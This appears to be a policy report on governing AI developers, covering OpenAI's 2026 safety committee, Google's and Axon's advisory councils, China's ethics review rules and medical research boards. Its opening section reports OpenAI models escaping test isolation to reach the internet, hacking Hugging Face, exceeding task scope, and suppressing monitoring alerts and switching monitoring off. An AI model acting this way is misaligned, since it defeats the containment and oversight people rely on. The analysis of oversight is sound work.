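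Astra appeared to behave better than its predecessor, but staff might find it harder to notice if it did misbehave. The advisory group exists to make judgements such as whether that combination is safe enough. OpenAI published its own conclusion, but not the group's recommendation or any disagreement over it.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman confirmed US officials had reviewed Astra before its release under a voluntary scheme. Officials can have access to a model for up to 30 days, but the White House has not published the rules for these reviews, so it is unclear how strong an outside check they provide.

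In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its second model with a Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model is built to find and exploit security flaws and that at first only a small group of vetted customers could use it. By then, a Critical rating in practice required OpenAI to satisfy itself about the safeguards, not to stop work.

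### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Because he remains a government adviser, he has promised to take no part, in his government role, in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

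Christiano's appointment addressed an obvious weakness in the committee. Kolter is an expert in machine learning, but no member had Christiano's experience of alignment and of testing for dangerous capabilities. Christiano is also unusually willing to criticise the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not believe AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

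Christiano presented his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and urged people to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee is difficult to judge by that standard, because a member with his views may ask harder questions in private, but the public can see only what the company does afterwards. He joined too late to influence Astra's release.

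### The withheld model

OpenAI's new controls soon failed to isolate a model in training, which used a faulty network setting on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would be a great improvement on July if somebody on duty notices the problem and has permission to give the order.

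A week later OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. It "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

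This is the best evidence in 2026 that OpenAI's safety process could change a release decision. The company gave up something valuable because of a test result, before any outside accident with this model forced it to. But the evidence does not show who was responsible. The advisory group might have recommended against release and persuaded the chief executive, or the committee might have threatened to use its veto. Management might also have decided without pressure from either, since another scandal so soon after July would have been very damaging.

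Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the public explanation. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes her as saying that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A higher standard for release is reasonable because millions of people may use a released model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside the company.

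### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors, California sued the company and the foundation. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The state argues that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI put models it knew to be dangerous into a flawed test environment "without proper oversight". It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

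No court has ruled on any of this. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also pointed to its efforts since July to understand the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

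OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It would be useful to know how many of these incidents the committee had heard about, and when, because it would have had good reason to intervene in testing if it knew of dozens before July, while its powers could not have helped if it knew of none.

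The complaint also cites OpenAI's finding, reported in October, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If that is right, the stricter monitoring introduced after July needs protection from the models it covers, and directors need to know whether it has that protection, not only that it is in place.

The foundation, which includes the committee, is a defendant, but this is not an accusation against the committee's members. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than the 2025 memorandum, so the court may never decide whether the committee used its authority properly.

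The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to obey court orders to change its practices. Such an order could matter more than a fine. For example, a judge could forbid tests of hacking ability unless someone independent of the research team had approved the isolation and monitoring.

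Bonta's office has complained that OpenAI did not answer detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

### Why oversight did not prevent the July attack

The failure has two plausible explanations. OpenAI's reviewers may have concentrated on releases and neglected the risks of training and testing. Alternatively, the committee may have had the authority to deal with those risks but lacked the information or staff to use it.

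The strongest evidence that OpenAI's oversight focuses on releases comes from the company's own tests after the attack. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them to its own experiment. The framework encourages this imbalance, because the advisory group's main task is to review each deployment. The committee's 2024 arrangements likewise promised briefings on major releases. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published a month after the attack, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

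But the framework does cover significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of accident 15 months earlier, when it warned in the framework that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk.

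Whether these rules applied in July depends on what counts as deployment. Researchers were examining the agents, not using them for ordinary work, so staff could have believed in good faith that the rules for internal deployment did not apply. But hundreds of hacking agents need containing in either case, as anyone who considered the purpose of the rules would have seen. A focus on releases is therefore a good explanation of why the advisory group might not have reviewed the test.

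It explains the committee's part less well. The memorandum expressly gives the committee oversight of development, and had done so for nine months when the attack occurred. The committee could therefore examine how OpenAI tested its models without waiting for a proposed release.

Lack of information is a more convincing explanation here. The committee relies on executives for most of what it knows. The executives had underestimated the model and did not know that it had escaped, so they could not have told the directors about the attack. If the state is right that there were earlier warning signs, executives may have seen them and failed to inform the committee. But if nobody saw them, the failure was in monitoring, and more frequent reports to the committee would not have corrected it.

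The directors could still have usefully asked in advance whether monitoring runs on every model that OpenAI tests for hacking ability. They needed to understand how such tests work to ask this, but did not need to know of any incident. Kolter has the technical background to ask it, but a part-time committee that also has to consider weapons, mental health and every major release may not get to examining the settings of a test environment.

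More staff might have helped the committee, since the memorandum does not give it its own investigators. The memorandum entitles the foundation to the company's research, models and employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the foundation and the company disagree. The committee could probably have got technical help by asking, but the employees providing it would have been examining the work of people who influence their careers.

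Employees can also warn directors informally, but they may be less willing to do so since OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers.

The committee's minutes and briefing papers from the first half of 2026 could settle much of this. If they never mention test environments, the committee probably saw its job as reviewing releases. If they show that executives told the committee isolation and monitoring were working, it probably had bad information. If the directors received an accurate account and accepted the risk, neither explanation is right and the committee misjudged the danger. OpenAI has little reason to publish these papers, but California could ask the court to order their disclosure.

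## Google and Axon: outside advisory councils

An outside advisory council cannot halt a release, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Google's council lasted nine days in 2019. An ethics board advised Axon, which makes police equipment, for several years, until most of the board's members resigned in 2022 over a plan for armed drones. OpenAI formed a council on well-being in 2025, and within a few months its members objected to a planned feature.

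### Google's nine-day council

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after protests over Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage. It also set up internal reviewers. According to 9to5Google (2019), a responsible innovation team made the first assessments, and a group of senior experts and a council of senior executives dealt with the hardest questions. On 26 March 2019 Google added an eight-member council of outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council.

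Google (2019) asked the council to consider "complex challenges" and provide diverse perspectives on the company's work. The topics included facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, according to Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google’s Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019). Members would serve for the rest of the year and meet four times, starting in April. A summary of their findings would appear by the end of the year, according to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019). Google did not promise in these announcements to bring any particular product to the council or to wait for its opinion.

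Critics objected almost at once to two of the members, Kay Coles James and Dyan Gibbens. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Days earlier she had attacked the Equality Act, a bill to protect people from discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity, saying it would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". Gibbens headed a drone company, which made her a sensitive choice after Project Maven. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, responded to the criticism of James by saying on Twitter that she knew worse about another member. *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, records these exchanges.

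Google closed the council on 4 April, apparently before it had met. Kent Walker (2019), then Google's chief legal officer, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council could not work as Google wanted "in the current environment". The company would go "back to the drawing board" and find other ways of getting outside opinions. Walker did not mention James or Gibbens, or explain why replacing a member would not have been enough.

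Google had a reasonable case for including James. People of all political views use its products, and a panel of like-minded academics might well misjudge how conservatives would react to a decision. But the council was to discuss fairness, and critics could reasonably ask how she would judge a program that treated transgender people badly. Schuett and colleagues recommend letting a council choose its own later members, but that would not have prevented this dispute, which was over the first members, all picked by Google.

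Closing the council embarrassed Google but did not interrupt any reviews, since the internal groups still handled them. Nobody can tell whether the company would have followed the council's advice, because the council closed before giving any.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes body cameras, police software and the Taser, a weapon that disables people with an electric shock. Its AI ethics board brought together experts in technology, policing and privacy. The board's greatest success came in 2019, when Axon decided not to put face recognition in its body cameras. The technology would have let the police identify people as they walked past an officer.

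In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members later listed this among their achievements. They also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, to support legislation on licence plate readers, and to set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. Advisers have an interest in claiming influence, and Axon may also have had commercial reasons for these changes. But these members denounced the company in the same statement, so they had little reason to flatter it.

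Axon asked the board in 2021 and again in May 2022 about a trial of Taser-equipped drones with a few police departments. A majority opposed the trial both times, the second time by 8 to 4, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

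Later that month a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan.

| | Trial that the board considered | Plan that Axon announced |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A few police departments | Schools and other public places |
| Purpose | Avoid some police shootings | Stop mass shootings |
| When the drone would act | When an officer might otherwise fire a gun | In response to AI-powered surveillance |
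| Consultation | Two requests for advice | None on any use in schools, according to the board's chair |

Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to disable them. Members had pleaded with Axon to pull back before the announcement. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

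Smith defended his haste on the grounds that the drone could save lives and that the public should hear about it during the debate on school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Friedman answered that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so no emergency justified "jumping over the head of the board" (quoted in Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Friedman's argument is stronger, because Smith could have consulted the board within days and still taken part in the debate.

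Axon halted the project on Sunday 5 June, and nine board members announced their resignations the next day. Schuett and colleagues put the board at eleven members, Fortune at twelve, and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) at thirteen. Twelve fits the vote best. If that is right, at least one of the nine had voted for the limited trial, and so did not object to every armed drone. The nine also said in their statement that they were leaving because Axon had broken its commitment to consult the board.

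Smith called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions, and said the company would keep seeking diverse perspectives. Axon said the project was paused, not cancelled. The Markup reported that Axon bought a maker of military drones in 2023. The purchase shows that the company was still interested in drones, but not that it had revived the plan for schools.

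### Persuading, resigning and forbidding

The board, which never had the power to forbid anything, influenced Axon by persuading its managers and, at the end, by making a decision damaging to the company's public reputation.

Council members persuaded Axon to give up a possible face recognition feature, but did not persuade it on the drone, which Smith, the chief executive, had been promoting himself. Management weighs advice against whatever else it wants, and in this case the advice opposed the chief executive's own idea. The announced plan also depended on constant live surveillance, which the members had warned Axon against for years.

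A company can lose customers, recruits and political goodwill when its advisers resign in public. Axon halted its drone project a day before the nine resignations became public. It may have known that they were coming, or it may have been reacting to the wider criticism. A threat to resign can influence a company even if nobody carries it out, so the board may still have affected the decision, but the order of events makes it hard to estimate how much.

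Members can also use resignation as leverage only once. The nine wrote that the board had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of making, which let them inform the public and legislators early. They lost that view when they left. A member who stays after being overruled may help prevent the next mistake, but may also lend credibility to a company that keeps making them.

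If Axon's board had held a veto, its 8 to 4 vote would have banned the trial. That may not have been a better decision, because the trial concerned cases in which a Taser might replace a gun, and a third of the voters did not share the majority's objection. A veto also might not have stopped the school plan, because Axon did not bring it to the board. The board could have blocked that plan only if Axon had agreed in advance not to announce or develop any new weapon without its approval.

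### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, the council had eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI later listed six on its website without explaining the difference.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council whose members advise the company, ask it questions, and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The members have regular check-ins and recurring meetings with staff. The company says, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

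The members have had some influence on product details. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted several of them about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also reports that the company worked with council experts on its safety features, and announces one that lets adult users name a trusted contact.

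Hours after OpenAI introduced its wellbeing council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Council members expressed strong reservations. When OpenAI told them in January 2026 that it was going ahead with adult mode, they were unanimously opposed and furious. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*.

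The same report supports the worry about minors. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof. It planned to allow only text and to monitor long-term effects, and it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships.

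OpenAI officials were also uncomfortable on principle with banning sexual content for adults, and some employees pointed out that people had once used similar reasoning to ban gay and transgender topics. But Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue, so the company had a financial interest in allowing it.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, planned for the first quarter, saying it was prioritizing other products. By 26 March it had put the feature on hold indefinitely. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

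The company therefore ended up close to what its advisers wanted, but it is doubtful that they caused this. OpenAI heard their unanimous objection in January and continued with its plans. The indefinite hold was reportedly due to pressure from staff and from investors, who saw considerable risk for a small commercial gain. OpenAI was also dropping other consumer products at the time, including its video app Sora. The council may have contributed indirectly, because its objection reached the press in March, after the postponement but before the indefinite hold, and employees who shared its concerns could cite it. A leak can thus hurt a company's reputation even if no adviser resigns, though advisers cannot rely on a leak happening.

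### Expertise, candour and early warning

The strongest argument for an advisory council is that it brings in knowledge the company lacks. A psychologist who studies adolescents is more likely than a software engineer to foresee how a lonely 15-year-old will respond to a flirtatious chatbot.

Outsiders, such as professors on an advisory council, can also be blunter than employees because their careers are elsewhere and they risk far less. Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI vice president who opposed adult mode, later lost her job. According to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI attributes this to an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not to her views on the feature. Whatever the reason, colleagues who saw her leave may hesitate to object.

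How early a council can warn management depends on when management consults it. Axon first brought the drone trial to its board the year before Smith's announcement, which left time for two rounds of advice. OpenAI's council first met only the week before Altman announced adult mode, so it had little time to advise him on whether to do so.

### Credibility without control

The main criticism of advisory councils is that they let a company benefit from its advisers' reputations while it keeps every decision for itself. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that Google hoped outside experts would help it avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble. A company could avoid these by making better decisions, or merely by appearing to. Parents who read about OpenAI's council might assume that its psychologists had approved adult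 mode, though all of them reportedly opposed it.

Defenders can say that these companies did not hide the limits. OpenAI stated in writing that it remained responsible for its decisions, and Axon's members knew that their role was "advisory only". The limits are also reasonable, since managers are accountable for the consequences of a product and part-time advisers are not. This defense explains why the councils lacked a veto, but it does not address the complaint about borrowed credibility, because the public usually cannot see when management rejects the advice.

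A company could help with that by promising to publish its council's advice on each major product, with a reply, before the launch. Axon's board was preparing such a report when Smith made his announcement. The public knows of the objections at OpenAI only because somebody talked to a reporter. Managers may share fewer unfinished ideas with people who will write about them, and council members may soften their language. But publication would make advice harder to ignore without giving outsiders a veto.

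### Interview studies

Researchers have interviewed people who work on AI ethics inside companies but have learned little about outside councils. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and examines the organisational obstacles and personal risks they face. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) covers similar staff over three years and notes that their teams are new and small and rely partly on contractors and volunteers. Both studies help explain why a company might want outside advisers, but neither tests whether such advisers improve its decisions.

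The closest evidence on boards is about internal ones. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, universities, government and nonprofits. Eight described a board at their organisation that reviews algorithms. Seven of the others thought such a board would be promising, and one thought their organisation was too small for one.

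Three of the eight boards have no power to make decisions. The other five can approve or reject a system, by majority, consensus or unanimous vote, or through their co-chairs. Some boards review every algorithm, but one health-sector board reviews a project only if the developers ask. Five of the eight rely on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get reviews from them on time because their main jobs came first.

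Hadley and colleagues conclude that such boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, that support from leadership matters a great deal, and that the tension with profit is the greatest obstacle. These conclusions rest on what a few people believe about their own organisations. The researchers found 35 people to contact, partly through social media, referrals and a conference on fairness in AI, and about half took part. People who care about responsible AI were therefore more likely to be in the sample, and they may think better of review boards than their colleagues do.

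Most of the boards could not show that they were effective either. Four had no settled measure of success. One health-sector board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which is useful if someone also checks what it missed. A finance board treated the absence of public failures as success, a standard Axon's ethics board would have met until Smith announced the drone.

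## Ethics review committees: China's AI rules and medical research boards

Google and Axon could overrule their advisers because no law required the advisers' approval. In China, and in medical research in many countries, some projects cannot legally start until a committee approves them. China has required such committees for sensitive AI research since December 2023. Medical boards are about 50 years old, so researchers have had much longer to study how they decide.

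### China's 2023 measures

China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* in 2023. The measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, along with other research and development that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. The South China Morning Post cites as background the case of He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies and received a three-year prison sentence in 2019.

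An organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas. The measures do not define "sensitive", which leaves a company some room to argue that it needs no committee. A committee has at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other organisations. At least five must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. With five present, that means four votes, so a three-to-two split produces no decision and the project cannot start.

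The committee can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it. It must also check on approved projects, usually at least once a year, and may suspend or end them. Its power to halt research is clearer than that of Anthropic's officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The authorities can penalise organisations that start a project without approval or obstruct a review, and committee members who show favouritism or neglect their duties.

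The members' independence is less secure. The organisation provides the committee's staff, offices and money, and must take "effective measures" to let it work independently. But the rules don't specify who appoints the members, and they give no specific protection to an employee who votes against a manager's project. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid displeasing the organisation.

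For the riskiest work, the measures add a second review by outside experts. Three of the seven types of work listed concern AI: systems that join people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk.

### The AI rules of 2026

Separate trial measures now apply to AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies issued them on 20 March 2026, after a consultation that began in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). The ministry announced them two weeks later. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the measures took effect when issued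 and rely on the 2023 text for much of their detail.

Under the AI measures, a committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It considers whether a project benefits people, treats them fairly, remains controllable, can be explained, leaves a record of who is responsible, and protects privacy. An organisation without a suitable committee must hire a service centre, an outside body that conducts reviews under government supervision. A centre may not do both the first and second reviews of the same project.

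Geopolitechs' translation of the committee requirement is narrower than its commentary, because the translation refers back to the 2023 rule on sensitive research. The commentary claims that every company developing AI must set up a committee.

The committees also serve political aims. In its introduction to the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the American research centre CSET says their task is to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". Refusing a program because it might spread criticism of the government would be part of a committee's job, so many refusals would not necessarily mean that AI had become safer.

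### A forklift project under the Chinese rules

A hypothetical private company is developing software that drives forklifts unsupervised among warehouse workers. The project is on the list for a second review because the software is highly autonomous and could injure people.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Head of the project | Before work starts | Describes the algorithm, data, tests and users, assesses the risks and adds an emergency plan |
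| First review | The company's committee | 30 days after accepting the application | Approves the project after the company adds tests in poor light |
| Second review | At least five outside experts, convened by the provincial authorities | 30 days after receiving the request | Find the committee's opinion lawful and reasonable |
| Final decision | The company's committee | None stated | Approves the project on the basis of the experts' opinion |
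| Follow-up | The company's committee | Usually at least every six months | Examines accidents and near misses |

If both reviews take the full 30 days, approval takes about two months. If the committee refuses, the project head has three working days to appeal, and the same committee hears the appeal. In a public emergency, a committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours. *Human Research Protections during Emergencies*, a survey of rapid reviews in research on people, found only limited evidence on how well they work.

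Three months after approval, the company doubles the number of forklifts, and near misses rise from two a month to nine. The head of the project must report the change in risk promptly, and the committee can then suspend the tests. If he doesn't report it, the committee may not find out until the next follow-up, after workers have had three more months of near misses.

The outside experts might also never see the project, because the company's own committee decides whether an activity is on the list. The committee could reason that the software is not "highly autonomous" because any worker can press a stop button. American agencies make a similar decision about whether a use of AI is high-impact.

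Another exemption, which may matter more for chatbots, lets a project skip the second review if China's rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media already require registration or approval and that process includes ethical requirements. Many of the systems that can influence public opinion have to register under those rules, so their outside check may come from the officials who handle registration instead of a panel of experts.

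### How companies apply the rules

Little has been published about what the committees do in practice. The law firm Zhong Lun advises that a functioning ethics committee has become a vital criterion when AI companies register their algorithms. This gives companies a commercial reason to have one, but a committee formed for registration may do little else. A guide to the 2026 measures in China Electronics News acknowledges that AI companies lack technical methods, complete standards and tools for managing ethics.

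In May 2026 the government launched a pilot programme in provinces that already host national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists its tasks, which include guiding organisations in setting up committees and exploring how to build service centres. So parts of the system were still being set up after the rules took effect.

Organisations must send the government an annual report on their committee's work and on any listed projects. The 2023 measures call for openness about review procedures but do not require anyone to publish the decisions. If the government released figures on how often committees refuse projects, require changes or suspend work, researchers could at least tell whether the committees ever object.

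### What medical boards may refuse

China's committees developed from older ones in medicine, as *History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* (2024) explains. The American version of these medical committees is the institutional review board (IRB). Congress required these boards in 1974 after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis. The agency did not offer the infected men penicillin for decades after it became the standard treatment. The United States now has about 2,300 boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress.

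Researchers generally need a board's approval before they begin. The board checks that they have minimised the risks and will tell participants enough to give informed consent. It can ask for changes or refuse. Under federal rules, a university's management may block a study that the board has approved but may not approve one that the board has refused. If a company gave its review council this power, management could still cancel any release but could not go ahead over the council's objection.

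### Different verdicts on the same study

The value of a veto depends on the judgement behind it, and medical boards often judge the same study differently. In the early 2000s, researchers planning a low-risk observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs had to seek approval for each site. They had designed the study to qualify for a shortened review. Ten sites granted one, 31 required a full review, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

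Local conditions can justify some variation, but hardly a range from no review to outright refusal. Company councils would probably disagree at least as much about a new AI model, because they have fewer precedents to follow. A company that could choose among several councils would also have a reason to pick the most lenient one.

Medical researchers increasingly have such a choice, because they can use an independent board with no ties to the institution that runs the study. These boards reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that boards seeking revenue will approve too much. In 2009 GAO reported on an undercover test in which it asked three independent boards to approve a study of a medical device it had invented. One board approved the study, and that board later closed. Three boards are too few to estimate how often such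 mistakes happen, but the method is good, and a company could test its own council by sending it a release file with a serious flaw.

Boards may also spend their time on the wrong questions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises research by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 board panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Some members may have weighed these matters without discussing them. Still, correcting a form is easier than judging a risk, and a company council with a lot to read and little time would also be tempted to focus on the paperwork.

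### Whether boards protect participants

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) was the first such review of research on American institutional review boards (IRBs). It found 43 studies, which mostly described how the boards work and how much their decisions vary. The studies left largely unanswered whether the boards reduced harm to participants.

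Twelve years later, GAO found that the two federal agencies in charge had still not assessed how well the boards protect people. The agencies had not decided how to do this, partly because nobody had validated a measure of success. A board's effect is also hard to separate from that of the others who protect participants. Abdirisak observes in *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to research projects.

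The agencies inspect boards to check whether they follow the regulations, but they carry out few inspections. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, and the Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At these rates, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years.

The boards may still have prevented many abuses just because researchers know that a study like Tuskegee would not get approval. But after almost fifty years, with thousands of boards and a large body of law, the government could not demonstrate their effect. A handful of company councils that review a few secret releases a year will have even more trouble demonstrating theirs.

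### Stanford's condition for funding

Federal policy tells medical research boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which leaves a gap in their review of AI research. A board might ask whether volunteers in a face recognition study had consented, but not whether a government could use the program to track dissidents. Many boards do not review AI research at all if it has no human participants.

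Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, a panel they created at Stanford University to fill this gap. The panel has leverage because an AI institute at the university releases a grant only after the researchers have completed the review. The researchers write a short statement of their project's risks to society and how its design reduces them. At least two academics from different fields comment, and the panel may ask for a response. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

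In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Panel members raised new ethical issues in 26 of the 35 small proposals. One team seeking a large grant was designing an AI tutor to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the program might learn to concentrate on students who were unlikely to drop out anyway. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity and to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room.

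Some promises were less useful. A team developing sensors that detect stress at work agreed to explain its privacy protections in all its papers, but these explanations would do little to restrain an employer who bought a similar device without those protections.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% (about 13 projects) felt that the review had influenced their project's design. The true share across all 35 could be anywhere from 37% to 71%, depending on how the other 12 teams would have answered. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change. One team made privacy its leading research question. Another researcher heard the panel's concerns about data collection after the data had been collected.

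Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few people had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. The panel's creators ran the survey, and the answers are self-reports from people who may want more grants. "Influence" could mean a new research question or just a better paragraph in the proposal, and nobody checked whether the finished projects did less harm.

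The interviews suggest why counting rejections can understate a review's effect. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. A company council could have this effect on a product team without voting against a release. But a medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped to decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms, which is the question a release council has to answer.

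The Stanford panel also acts much earlier than a release council, when a design is still easy to change. AI conferences, by contrast, review research after it is finished. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). By the time a company's council sees a model, the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could hold a review when they allocate resources such as new staff positions. An AI developer could do the same when it allocates computing power for a large training run.

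### Data monitoring committees

Medical boards and the Stanford panel mainly judge plans. In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee also watches the results as they come in. Its members are doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial. They can see which patients received the drug and which received a placebo, while the doctors treating those patients usually cannot. The committee can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial because the drug is causing harm, or because it works so well that withholding it would be wrong.

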